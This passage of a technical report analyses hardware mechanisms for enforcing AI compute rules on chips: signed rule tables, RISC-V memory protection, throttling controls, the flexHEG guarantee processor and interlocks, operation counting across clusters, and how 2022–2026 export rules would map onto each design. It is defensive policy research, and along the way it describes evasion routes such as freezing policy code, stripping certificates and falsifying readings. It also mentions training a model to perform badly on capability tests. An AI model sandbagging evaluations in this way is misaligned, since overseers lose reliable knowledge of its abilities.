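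The designers must also choose which comparisons a row can make. If each row holds only one, no single row can encode "slow the chip if it has more than 100 links and draws more than 500 watts". The issuer can get the same effect with two rows: "if it has 100 links or fewer, run normally", then "if it draws more than 500 watts, slow down". But the search stops at the first row for any chip with 100 links or fewer, so no later rule applies to those chips. Rows with two comparisons would avoid this but need more circuitry.

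Permitted ranges limit the damage from a bad table. For example, the circuit might accept a threshold for rule A only between 10^12 and 10^16 cycles, or about 8 minutes to 58 days at two billion cycles a second. Without such limits, a careless issuer or a thief with the table-signing key could set the threshold to zero, or to the largest 64-bit number, which would take nearly three centuries to reach. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes within the range could need fewer approvals than changes to the whole system, because an error there does less harm. However, the designers must guess how far a rule will move during the chip's life.

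Actions are limited in the same way as fields. The issuer can select only actions that the chip has an enforcement point for, so a chip built only to stop its arithmetic units cannot later close its links.

### Physical Memory Protection in RISC-V processors

Ordinary processors already contain hardware rule tables. RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, includes an optional unit called Physical Memory Protection (PMP), which controls the memory addresses that software may use. In RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, each row of the PMP table has an address register, which helps define a memory range, and an 8-bit configuration register. The configuration register has separate bits to allow reading, writing and executing, a setting that selects how to interpret the address or turns the row off, and a lock bit that prevents changes until the next reset.

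A processor can have no rows, 16 or 64. On a 32-bit processor, 16 rows occupy 80 bytes.

The lowest-numbered row that covers any byte of a memory access decides whether the access succeeds. If that row covers only some of the bytes, the access fails, whatever the row's permission bits are. If no row covers any of the bytes, the access succeeds when it comes from firmware in machine mode, the highest privilege level, and fails when it comes from the operating system or an application.

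Row order determines which rule applies when several rows match the same address. *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection* (Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Keystone, a system for isolating sensitive programs, orders its rows. The first row blocks access to Keystone's own security software, the middle rows protect the isolated programs, and the last row opens the remaining memory to the operating system. If the operating system's row came first, it would match every address and the protective rows would have no effect.

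PMP differs from a signed table because firmware writes the rows and the unit does not check who approved them. The protection therefore depends on that firmware and on the secure boot process that verifies it. An evaluator that checks the issuer's signature in its own circuits would not rely on firmware to ensure that the rows are approved.

The logic that applies the rows can be very small. The checker in Rocket Chip, an open-source processor design, takes only 48 lines of hardware code. Cheang and colleagues used a computer to prove, in about 41 seconds, that the checker follows their formal version of the rules. They acknowledge that this does not prove the whole mechanism correct, because a memory access may bypass a rule if the processor has stored an earlier address lookup. Software has to clear these stored lookups whenever it changes a row.

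An AI chip would face a similar problem if it checked a partner's ID only when a link opened. A partner that the issuer had removed from the list would stay connected until the link closed. The chip should therefore recheck its open links whenever it loads a new table.

Rocket Chip also had an error in how it locked rows. Some rows take the start of their range from the previous row's address register, so locking such a row should lock that register too. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) reports that Rocket Chip did not do this, so privileged software could move the start of a locked range without a reboot. A proof of the checker alone would miss this error because the checker takes the register contents as given.

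The added silicon area is modest. Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex*, generated circuit layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core, with and without a 16-row table. The table added about 24,000 gate equivalents (each the area of one simple logic gate), including 17,500 for the checker. This made the core 42% larger, but would add only about 0.6% to the area of a complete security chip built around it.

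Memory for the chip list would take more space than the evaluator. Four kilobytes of on-chip memory occupy about 63,000 gate equivalents by Riedel and colleagues' rule of thumb. With the signature processor of about 9,000 gates from Petrie's off-switch estimate, the total is about 96,000 gate equivalents. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.001% of the transistors in an H100. The estimate excludes the measuring circuits, the wiring and any protection against physical attack.

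PMP also shows how users can outgrow a fixed table format. The original format could not let applications use a region of memory while denying it to machine-mode firmware, so an attacker might trick the firmware into running code from that region. RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention* fixed this by adding a control register and changing the meaning of the lock bit. The format had few spare bits, so the extension marks shared memory with a combination of permission bits that had been reserved. Changing the table contents cannot add these functions to a processor that lacks the new circuits.

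### Errors that a correct evaluator does not prevent

A table with a genuine signature that passes every range check can still give the wrong result, even if the evaluator applies it perfectly. Riedel and colleagues warn that mistakes in configuring PMP can create vulnerabilities, and the specification shows how several kinds of mistake could happen.

Some rows can never take effect. In PMP, a range matches no address if its start is at or above its end. In a table for AI chips, an earlier row can prevent a later one from ever applying. Suppose the issuer wants to slow a chip at 9 × 10^14 cycles and stop it at 10^15, and puts the rows in that order. Every count high enough to stop the chip also matches the earlier row, so the chip slows down but never stops.

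Rows can also conflict, and the evaluator settles every conflict by row order, which may be wrong. If the issuer swapped the two rows in the worked table, the owner could attach an unlisted chip that kept requesting a link. The evaluator would match the link row each time, refuse the link and ignore the row for rule A. The licensed chip could then run forever on one license, although each row is correct by itself.

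A small mistake in a table can disable a rule if the default is unsafe. In the worked table, the chip runs normally when no row matches, so a mistyped field code in row 1 would leave the chip with no cycle limit. PMP has the same kind of default for machine-mode firmware, which can use any memory that no row covers. The Smepmp extension lets designers reverse this default, and RISC-V International calls blocking by default the safer approach.

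Blocking by default makes it easier to lock out lawful users. If a PMP table exists but all its rows are off, every memory access by the operating system and applications fails. On an AI chip, one wrong digit in an ID could cut a legitimate chip off from its group, and an empty table could stop the chip. The circuit that accepts new tables must therefore keep working when the rest of the chip has stopped, so that the issuer can correct the error. If the issuer sends the same table to every chip, a mistake in it would reach all of them, which is a good reason to run automated checks before signing.

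Many of these errors come from using one table for unrelated rules. A better design would give each enforcement point its own table. The arithmetic units would run only while the cycle count was below 10^15, and a link would open only if the other chip was on the list. Each table would need only one row and would block by default, so the unlisted chip's requests would no longer affect the cycle limit. RISC-V processors already combine separate checks in this way. RISC-V International's *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* adds a table for the operating system, and a memory access succeeds only if it passes both that table and the existing checks.

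Separate tables would not help a lawful user whose work conflicts with the rule itself. A weather service that needs 300 connected chips would still fail rule B. The issuer would have to give it a different list, on chips built to hold a longer list.

### Actions between running and stopping

A row could also slow the chip. In the Princeton University study *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow AI work without stopping everything else on the chip. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and assumed that some other system would decide when to slow it.

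They compared limits on several parts of the GPU's memory system and selected four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on the smaller "shared memory" inside each core. The table shows how much performance drops when each control cuts its resource to one-eighth or makes L2 responses eight times slower. A language model processes a prompt during "prefill" and generates its answer during "decode".

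| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to stabilize in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measured |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

Ma and Forzani summarize the hardware needed as fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) per control, although two of their own figures are slightly higher. Even the slowest control, L2 size, takes effect in about 57 microseconds (80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz). The study gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently because of an arithmetic error. This control is the slowest because the chip keeps using data already in the cache until new data replaces it.

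Each control has preset levels, and the chip can switch between them in one cycle. This suits a rule table well, because the action byte could select the control and the level byte its setting. For the effect to be predictable, a stricter level must always slow the chip more. Ma and Forzani rejected another way of shrinking the L2 cache partly because it didn't meet this condition.

A single percentage can mislead because a control's effect depends on the workload. Delaying L2 responses cuts decode speed by 80% but barely affects prefill, so an issuer that chose the wrong control might achieve almost nothing. Combining controls reduces performance further, but most pairs in the simulation left more performance than multiplying their separate effects would predict. For example, two controls that each halved performance would together leave a quarter of it if their effects multiplied.

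The selected controls slowed five of six other programs, including scientific computing and graphics software, much less than they slowed the language model. The exception was a physics simulation that, like the language model, relies on shared memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly every program. Throttling could therefore spare some of the lawful users whom rule A would stop, although six programs is a small sample.

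The study simulated only a model answering prompts. The prefill results may carry over to training, which also uses large matrix multiplications, but the study did not simulate a training run. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting software for a throttled chip would recover little speed because the programs they used already adapt to limited resources. They did not test software written specifically to get around the controls, and they assumed that an attacker cannot alter the chip.

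For rule A, throttling could provide a warning before the chip stops. The table for the arithmetic units would run the chip at full speed below 9 × 10^14 cycles, halve its L2 bandwidth from there to 10^15, and stop it by default. At two billion cycles a second, the owner would have about 14 hours of slower operation to get a new license.

Throttling is less useful as a substitute for stopping. If throttling cut training speed by 80%, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would still finish, in about 145 days. An owner with five times as many chips could still finish it in 29 days.

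## Processors that run signed policy code

Unlike a fixed evaluator, a policy engine can enforce a weekly limit on refused connections without a dedicated counter, because its code can keep a list of refusals in memory. The main proposal for such an engine is flexHEG, which began as an idea of the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

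The guarantee processor in flexHEG's tamper-protected enclosure is a small general-purpose computer that inspects the work of one or more AI chips. In the mildest version, it only signs certificates about what the chips have done, and the owner decides whether to show the certificates to anyone. In stricter versions, it also blocks work that breaks a rule.

### Why flexHEG needs general-purpose logic

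Petrie and colleagues describe the risks they want to address as speculative to varying degrees. They therefore want governments to be able to write the rules later, when the risks are clearer, without replacing the chips.

Some of the rules that Petrie and colleagues consider are procedures, which a table of thresholds can't carry out. For example, a device could require regular tests of a model's abilities during training and refuse to continue if the model scored above a limit. They acknowledge that a developer could get around this rule by training the model to do badly on the tests.

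Secrecy is another reason, because rival states are unlikely to show each other how they train their models. A guarantee processor could read the training details, combine them with reports from other chips, and release only a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations".

But no program can determine what the computation doesn't reveal. For example, the chip performs the same computation in a search for flaws in a computer system whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

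Dalrymple's original, more ambitious plan was for chips to enforce an agreed ruleset without reporting anything to an authority, using software with no bugs. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cited HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. In their report, he and his co-authors judge the full plan infeasible for early versions. They expect those versions to need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify trusting a device that much before it had been widely used.

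### What the guarantee processor can read

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. The processor also needs a reliable clock, a random number generator, and hardware for encryption and signatures. To guard against backdoors, they suggest running the same code on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority.

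The accelerator's memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, so reading it could confirm claims about the model's design. The instructions sent by the host computer show what work the accelerator was given, but they are good evidence only if the accelerator executes them as given. Performance counters give the number of operations directly, but the guarantee processor can rely on that number only if the circuits and firmware that produce it are trustworthy. Power use is much less specific, but an owner can't easily falsify it without physical changes.

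Network traffic matters most for large training runs, because one chip's share of the work may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processor has to follow the data between chips to determine what the group is doing. Using several sources also makes cheating harder, since the owner must keep the false readings consistent.

The guarantee processor could also check some of the accelerator's arithmetic. It would read the inputs and outputs of randomly chosen operations, recompute part of each result, and compare. With 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power, it could recheck at most about 0.5% of the work. If an owner falsified 1,000 matrix multiplications of equal size, random checks at that rate would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. This assumes that the guarantee processor reads the real contents of memory, which an attacker might be able to prevent.

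Keeping a full record of the work is harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator might generate 10 kilobytes of operation descriptions a second. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators working together would generate a gigabyte a second, too much for every device to keep a copy. Most rules about large runs would therefore need many guarantee processors to share the analysis, even though each can run any program.

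### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne prefer to get reliable readings through an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor controls the interlock or reads the data inside it. An owner who removes the interlock also cuts off the accelerator's data, so the interlock can serve as an enforcement point too. Its operation doesn't depend on how the accelerator works inside, which makes it easier to adapt to chips from different companies.

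Encryption lets the interlock enforce rule B, the limit of 255 named partners. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to approved chips, encrypted with their public keys. Unapproved chips can't read the data. Using one key per sender works well when a chip sends the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one device gets the keys of every chip that sends to it, and could use them to read or forge those chips' messages.

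The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's computing units, the more data it must handle. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for an H100, assuming that encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte:

| Data path | Traffic per second | Encryption work as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, which connects nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
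| PCIe, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits might do this work more efficiently, but the interlock would still need upgrades as data links get faster. A device that only measures could go longer without upgrades. A simpler interlock could read passing data and leave encryption to other hardware, but the check would then also depend on that hardware.

### From signed package to decision

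Suppose the issuers want a chip to close its links for a day if it refuses more than three connections within seven days. They write a program, mark it version 8, and sign the package. The owner can download it or bring it in on a drive, because the signatures protect it however it arrives.

The guarantee processor first copies the package into memory that the host computer can't change, so that the owner can't replace the code after it has been checked. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole package, and verifies that a quorum of authorized parties has signed it.

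Next, it compares the version number with the minimum in its monotonic counter. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for approving updates counts valid signatures but doesn't check the version. The version number should therefore be inside the signed file, where the owner can't alter it without invalidating the signatures.

Version 7 keeps running until version 8 is completely loaded. The guarantee processor then switches to the new code and raises the minimum version to 8. If it raised the minimum before copying the code, a power cut could leave the chip with no policy it would accept.

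The new program starts with an empty list. Each time the interlock refuses a connection, the program reads the clock, adds the time to the list, and deletes entries more than seven days old. When the list reaches four entries, the program requests a one-day closure and the interlock closes the links. The owner must not be able to set the clock, since moving it forward by a week would empty the list.

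The list must also survive a power cut. The guarantee processor could keep the list in ordinary flash memory and store the list's latest hash in a small protected memory that the owner can't write to. After a restart, a mismatch between the list and the stored hash would show that someone had changed the list or restored an old copy. Petrie and Aarne ask for both kinds of memory, with room for months of logs. At 10 kilobytes a second, three months of operation descriptions would take about 78 gigabytes.

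Finally, the guarantee processor records the decision, the time, and the policy version in a signed log entry, which the owner can show to an auditor.

Unlike a rule table, a policy program may crash or never finish. The guarantee processor therefore needs a separate timer that closes the links if no decision arrives in time. If the links stayed open, an owner could escape the rule by finding an input that freezes the program.

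### Four ways to run policy code

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have a general-purpose processor, reconfigurable circuits, or both. They don't specify what form policy code should arrive in. The form affects how much damage a faulty policy can do and how much other software has to be correct.

The most direct option is native code, meaning the processor's own instructions. It runs fastest and needs the least supporting software. But a native program can read or change anything the processor lets it reach, possibly including the signature keys. Memory protection such as PMP, and the firmware that sets it up, must therefore confine it.

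An interpreter is a program that reads simple instructions, called bytecode, and carries them out one at a time. Its designers can leave out dangerous instructions, such as one that writes to any memory address. Many smart cards run small programs this way, using a reduced form of Java. Bytecode runs more slowly than native code, but the same policy can run on guarantee processors with different native instructions. The interpreter must be correct, because a flaw in it could let a policy bypass its restrictions.

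WebAssembly, a standard bytecode developed for web browsers, offers a more general sandbox. A WebAssembly program can use only its own memory and the functions the surrounding software provides. A policy could receive functions for reading power use and closing links, but none for sending messages. Developers can write policies in common languages such as C and Rust, using existing tools. However, the device needs software to check each program before it runs and a runtime to execute it, often by translating it into native code. The functions provided to the policy must also be correct.

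All of these approaches can run programs that never finish, unless the designers of the restricted bytecode leave out the instructions that make endless loops possible. A policy language without unbounded loops prevents this. Its programs can still go through every entry in a list if the list has a maximum length, and a tool can then calculate the longest possible running time before anyone signs the policy.

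No tool can answer such questions for every ordinary program. Petrie and Aarne cite this result from computing theory but are unsure how much it matters for AI workloads.

| How the policy runs | What it adds to the trusted computing base | Can a policy run forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Native code | Compiler, memory protection unit, and the firmware that configures it | Yes |
| Restricted bytecode | Compiler and interpreter | Only if the bytecode allows unbounded loops |
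| WebAssembly | Compiler, program checker, runtime, and the functions provided to the policy | Yes |
| Language without unbounded loops | Compiler or evaluator, and the tool that calculates the time limit | No |

The compiler appears in every row because people review the source code, but the chip usually runs a compiled version. A faulty or malicious compiler could turn a harmless policy into a harmful one. A simple policy language could avoid this if the chip evaluated the source text directly.

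A restricted language might also let designers permanently rule out certain policies. Dalrymple's original plan limited future rules, for instance to prevent updates that would force chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues say this would require a formal language that can define "reporting" precisely, enforced by firmware that nobody can update. They consider this probably infeasible for early devices, because the language would have to be general enough to express useful rules but simple enough for people to reason about.

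### Counting operations across a cluster

Rule C, which stops a training run at 10^26 operations, shows what a policy engine can add. Petrie and Aarne describe a method that guarantee processors could run as software:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets the operation count for that ID to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
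3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists the operation count of every source that could have contributed to the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Let Lᵢ(s) be the count that interlock i has for source s. When data arrives from chip j, interlock i sets Lᵢ(s) to the larger of Lᵢ(s) and Lⱼ(s). The total for the data on chip i is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sources. The policy stops the chip when that sum reaches 10^26.

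The interlocks need a separate count for each source because data often travels back and forth between chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back, labeled with a total of 3,000. If chip A kept only one total, it would add the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, chip A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

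Each entry uses 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, which is more than enough to count up to rule C's limit. Entries for a million sources take up about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

The relative overhead of sending a log depends on the size of each message. A 30-megabyte log adds 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer but doubles a 30-megabyte one. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the log shrinks to about 2.8 megabytes, which is still a burden on small, frequent messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarize the counts for groups of chips, and large clusters would probably need this.

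The log can also become outdated during a long message, because the accelerator keeps working and its new results might enter the later part of the message. The interlock could allow for this by adding a margin to its own count in advance and stopping the message if the accelerator exceeds that margin. The margin doesn't build up with each message, because receivers keep the highest count rather than adding repeated counts.

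Counts from other chips arrive with some delay, but this hardly matters for rule C. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so if every count were ten seconds old, the total would be too low by about 0.0004% of the limit. An owner who doubled the number of chips would reach the limit in about 14.5 days instead of 29.

The procedure can also be written in a policy language without unbounded loops, because the code only has to read a log with a known maximum size.

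Other gaps are harder to close. The log depends on an accurate count from each accelerator, which the interlock would have to get from performance counters, instructions, or power use. The log can also miss work that never leads to a message. For example, a chip might generate many attempts at a reasoning problem and send only the successful one.

### Data from outside the cluster

Under Petrie and Aarne's method, a half-trained model's file can carry a signed certificate with its full log, so when the developer resumes training on other chips, the count continues from where it stopped. But the developer could remove the certificate and load the file as if it were ordinary training data, and without a further check, the count would restart from zero.

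To prevent this, the interlock would record the hash and size of all data that arrives without a log. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where it came from, and sign a statement that people had produced it. The interlock would accept data whose hash matched the one in the statement.

Alternatively, the interlock could make the developer wait by accepting data only if an auditor or a public blockchain showed that the same hash had existed for a set time, such as three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer who split 10^27 operations into ten runs of 10^26 would then need at least 30 months, though ten runs have only nine waits between them, or 27 months. Adding the training time on 100,000 chips brings the total to about three years.

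The delay slows each model's training but doesn't leave the cluster idle. With runs of 29 days, an owner could train about four models in turn, working on the others while one waited. The rule would still prevent a quick jump to a much larger model, which seems to be its main purpose.

A three-month wait would be impractical for live questions from users. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data enter without an explanation and log the running total so that these couldn't add up to a large amount. For example, an allowance of one gigabyte a day would take more than two years to let in a model with 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. But text written by an earlier model could enter much faster and might pass on some of what that model had learned.

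Developers might also try to combine several simultaneous runs. Delaying the data sent between them by a few seconds could be enough to make this inefficient, since the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. The interlock could impose the delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

### Where the guarantee processor could sit

Current AI chips contain small processors that might be able to run policy code. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host computer and has access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. A firmware update could in principle add policy code there. However, Nvidia would have to cooperate, and outside auditors would find it hard to check firmware on a proprietary chip.

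Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. It sits between the server and the wider network, and some cards include programmable processors and encryption hardware. Data centers can also replace it without changing the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary to keep customers' virtual machines separate.

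In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards, so the cards can't monitor that traffic. Data could enter through one card, pass between GPUs, and leave through another card whose log omitted the original sources. To apply rule C, all the cards in the system would have to share a log, and the enclosure would have to protect the NVLink connections too.

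A chiplet, a separate piece of silicon in the same package as the main chip, could get closer to the data and would be harder to remove, but it would take longer to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced training.

A plug-in device would be easier to add. It could use a spare PCIe slot and read the GPU's memory through a feature that Nvidia already supports. But a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings as they pass through other components, and the accelerator could keep working if the owner removed the device. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data to protect it from the host, also blocked this memory access. Without a separate enforcement point, a plug-in device is better suited to producing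 evidence than to stopping a chip.

### Prototypes and alternatives in 2026

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which is only a small part of the proposal. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public demonstration of a complete flexHEG device, although unpublished or little-known work may exist.

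Other researchers are trying to verify AI work without a guarantee processor. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, a research proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a newer software prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. In tests with a 400-billion-parameter model, it needed about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply normally. At that rate, proving one reply in a hundred would add about 70% to the GPU time. FlashProve also doesn't count training operations or stop a chip, so it could replace only some of flexHEG's certificates.

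Recording network traffic may be cheaper. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems for making AI work verifiable, including how to create cryptographic commitments to data as it crosses the network. Such a commitment is a record, often a hash, that lets others detect whether the owner has later changed the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center. Passive splitters on the optical cables would copy the traffic, so the owner and the inspector wouldn't need to trust the same processor. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. Another device would remove information hidden in message timing or headers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering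 team for a few months. Their system would leave the accelerators unchanged, but an auditor might discover a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

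## Which rule changes each design can absorb

Much of the case for a policy engine is that it is future-proof, because the issuer can send new code when the rule changes. Governments changed their rules on AI chips and models often enough between October 2022 and November 2026 to test this claim. Suppose that every AI chip sold since 2022 had contained one of the three designs, along with circuits to count cycles and operations, identify linked chips, slow the chip's memory and links, and stop the chip.

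### Six rule changes from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips with a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which has about half the H100's link speed. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold, which brought the H800 under the rule, and added a threshold for performance relative to chip area.

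Link speed and peak arithmetic speed are properties of a chip's design, so the chip has nothing to measure. A check could have helped only by limiting the chip's speed. Under the 2022 rule, a table or policy code could have held an H100's links below 600 gigabytes a second. Under the 2023 rule, the same chip would have had to lose about 70% of its peak arithmetic speed, and that limit has to be enforced at a different point. Regulators might not have accepted either limit. The 2022 text also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the listed link speed, and a chip whose limit can be lifted by a signed update seems to fit that description.

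The US executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A chip that can total a run's operations could apply either threshold, but it would also need to detect the type of training data to select the right one.

If the chip had circuits that totaled the operations in a training run, the issuer could switch between the EU and American thresholds by changing one number in a table. The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations took effect in August 2025. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, DeepSeek's run took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for at least 54 days. At the same rate, that is about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the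 EU threshold and below the American one.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are harder to encode. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. This requires comparing two measurements, and a table row only compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. Policy code could compare the two if the original model's file came with a signed log of its operations.

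In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited the total performance of the chips most countries could import. The standard limit through 2027 was 790 million points per country, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Yang and Shah (2026) wrote in *BIS’s New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* that the rule nevertheless remained in effect. A chip cannot detect how many other chips its country has imported. A programmer would also have had to guess whether to encode the rule as issued or follow the government's announcement.

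On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Yang and Shah list the certifications an exporter must provide, including that US supply is sufficient, that the customer screens its users, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chip. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. The evidence that an exporter meets these conditions is in company records and test reports.

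On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced plans to limit exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Chinese companies have used computing power in these countries to train AI models, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate the rental of such computing power directly. A chip might be able to establish its approximate location but not who is renting it.

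In the table below, the columns for signed tables and policy code show whether the chip could have applied the new rule itself. A license counter on its own can enforce only rule A, so its column assumes the issuer applies the new rule before renewing a license.

| Rule change | Counter, with the issuer applying the rule | Signed table | Policy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export metrics, revised 2023 | Could stop chips in China but not slow them | Only with a built-in limit on peak arithmetic speed | Only with the same built-in limit |
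| US reporting thresholds, 2023 | Yes, relying on the developer's description of the run | 10^26: yes, with circuits that total a run. Biological data: no | 10^26: yes. Biological data: only with outside evidence about the data |
| EU thresholds, 2025 | Yes, relying on the developer's description of the run | 10^25: yes, with circuits that total a run. One-third rule: no | Yes, with signed operation logs |
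| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Yes | No | Only if the issuer supplied each country's total |
| H200 rule, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Southeast Asia restrictions, 2026 | Yes, if the law also covered chips already there | No | Only with reliable evidence of location |

Policy code clearly does better than a table only on the EU's one-third rule. Its other advantages depend on facts that someone outside the chip would have to supply.

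This comparison may undervalue policy engines. Officials could not control a chip after its sale, so they mostly wrote rules about sales. If chips could enforce rules about use, officials might write more such rules. IFP, for example, suggests hardware could confirm that a model has passed an evaluation without revealing anything else about the model.

### Missing sensors and missing actions

A program can't use a measurement that the chip doesn't take or perform an action that the chip has no circuit for. Petrie and Aarne list properties that a guarantee processor could measure or infer fairly directly: clock cycles, power use, the number of accelerators involved, and patterns of communication and memory use. Four of the six changes in the table depend at least partly on something else, such as a chip's location or the kind of data it processes.

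This limit is less strict for a chip that can read raw data. A program that reads the accelerator's memory can check for things the chip's designers never considered, while a circuit built to count bytes can do only that. Code can also estimate a quantity the chip doesn't measure from ones it does, such as the number of operations from power use, but less accurately. If the estimate could be 20% too high or too low, a limit of 10^26 operations would stop some runs at about 8 × 10^25 and let others reach about 1.25 × 10^26.

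Code can also sometimes make up for an action the hardware lacks. A chip that can only run or stop could run for three seconds in every ten, which would cut its total work by 70%. This might satisfy a rule about total work, but not the export thresholds, which apply to peak speed.

People can also supply facts that the chip can't sense. An auditor could inspect a training data set and sign a statement that it contains no biological sequences. The policy code would verify the signature and apply the higher threshold, but the guarantee would also depend on the auditor.

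When none of these substitutes is good enough, the rule has to wait for new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins active work. They allow one to four years for changing all leading designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. To this they add the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which older chips remain useful, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI.

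If manufacturers had started work on a missing sensor in October 2022, chips with that sensor would have replaced the older ones between mid-2026 and September 2030. All six rule changes had happened or been announced by November 2026.

How long older chips remain useful depends on how quickly companies buy new ones. Petrie and Aarne cite growth in installed Nvidia computing power of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, all the chips installed today would provide about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. At 1.5 times a year, falling to those shares would take 5.5 to 8 years, and the full estimate would become 6.5 to 12 years. Petrie and Aarne think growth may slow after 2030, because AI would by then need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

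Retrofitting could be faster. By one estimate, a flexHEG project could deploy firmware updates or add-on components within two to four years if these proved easy to integrate. But a retrofit can read only the signals available where it connects.

These delays are a good reason to build in more sensors than the first rule needs, even if the chip starts with a simple counter. But each extra sensor gives an attacker or a dishonest issuer another way to spy on the owner.

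### Unforeseen rules and complicated rules

Rule C, which limits a training run's total operations, is complicated, but engineers who foresaw it could build its accounting into fixed circuits. Programmability matters when the rule, or the work it covers, changes in a way nobody planned for.

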